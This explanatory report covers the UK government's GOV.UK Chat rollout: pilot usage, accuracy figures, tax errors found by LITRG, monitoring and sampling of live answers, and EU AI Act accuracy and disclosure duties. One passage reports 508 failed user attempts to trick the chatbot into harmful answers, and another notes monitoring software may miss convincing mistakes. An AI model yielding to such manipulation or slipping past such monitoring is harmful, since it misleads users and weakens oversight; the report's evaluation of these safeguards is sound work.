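| Pilot on the web | 10,136 | 23,838 |
| Four-week pilot in the GOV.UK app | 641 | 2,670 |
| Unadvertised release in the app, from 26 March 2026 | more than 7,800 by mid-May | more than 15,000 by mid-May |
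| Official launch, 14 May 2026 | open to all users of the app | – |

An earlier trial ended without a public release. The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reported that answers fell short of "the highest level of accuracy demanded for a site like GOV.UK" and that a few were hallucinated. Nearly 70 percent of users still found the answers useful. Two years later, accuracy had risen to 90 percent, from 76 percent in the earliest measurement, but the share of users who found the chatbot useful had risen only slightly, to 73 percent. The surveys covered different groups, but they suggest that user ratings are a poor substitute for checking the answers.

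The pilots revealed problems that the team could fix. For example, some people on the web got no answer because of how they phrased their question, so the developers had the chatbot ask for clarification. Users also made 508 attempts to trick it into giving harmful or inappropriate answers, and none succeeded. By the 3 ÷ n rule, this result is compatible with a success rate of up to 0.6 percent, and future attackers may be more skilful.

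The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) says that the chatbot performed as well after its unadvertised release as it did in the pilot. If most of the 15,000 questions were within the chatbot's scope, it answered about 1,300 inaccurately. Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* says the app has 563,000 registered users, so the number of errors could grow quickly even if accuracy stays the same.

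According to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), software monitors the live system after launch and flags possible problems for a person to review, and experts read conversation logs. Flagged answers can't provide an error rate because the software may overlook a convincing mistake, so someone has to grade a random sample to estimate it. Grading 300 answers a month would give a margin of error of about 3.4 points. That is enough to notice a fall from 90 to 80 percent, but not a fall to 88.

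In May 2026 the British tax group LITRG tested the chatbot on common tax questions and found weaknesses, which it described in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). Asked whether someone who gives a house to their sister owes capital gains tax, the chatbot said no, although they may well owe it. It also told a pensioner with £33,000 a year that they need not repay a heating payment, which is true only if other income doesn't take them over £35,000. LITRG found lower accuracy than the official 90 percent, but on a small sample. The official figure is an average over all topics, and tax is one of the topics people ask about most, so accuracy in daily use could be lower.

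The government disclosed the chatbot's accuracy score, but when it announced the wider release, it did not say what score the chatbot had needed to reach or what score would lead to its withdrawal. LITRG notes that taxpayers remain responsible for following the rules even if the chatbot misleads them. A user who acts on the wrong answer about the house could therefore face an unexpected tax bill.

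### What EU law requires suppliers to declare

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, a category that covers certain uses in areas such as employment, public benefits and the courts. The category probably includes an assistant that helps judges research the law, but probably not a tool that looks up a company's warehouse leases.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their life. In the instructions for use, suppliers must declare the level of accuracy and how they measured it. Article 13 requires the instructions to also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. If a supplier knows that its system does much worse on questions that need several documents, it can't report only the average.

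The Act sets no minimum accuracy, because the appropriate level depends on the use. Article 14 requires suppliers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware that they may trust the output too much. Article 72 requires suppliers to collect data on how their systems perform after release.

These duties, originally due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as those in courts and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Until then, a buyer who wants to know how a supplier measured the system's accuracy, or where it does worse, will usually have to ask for this in the contract.
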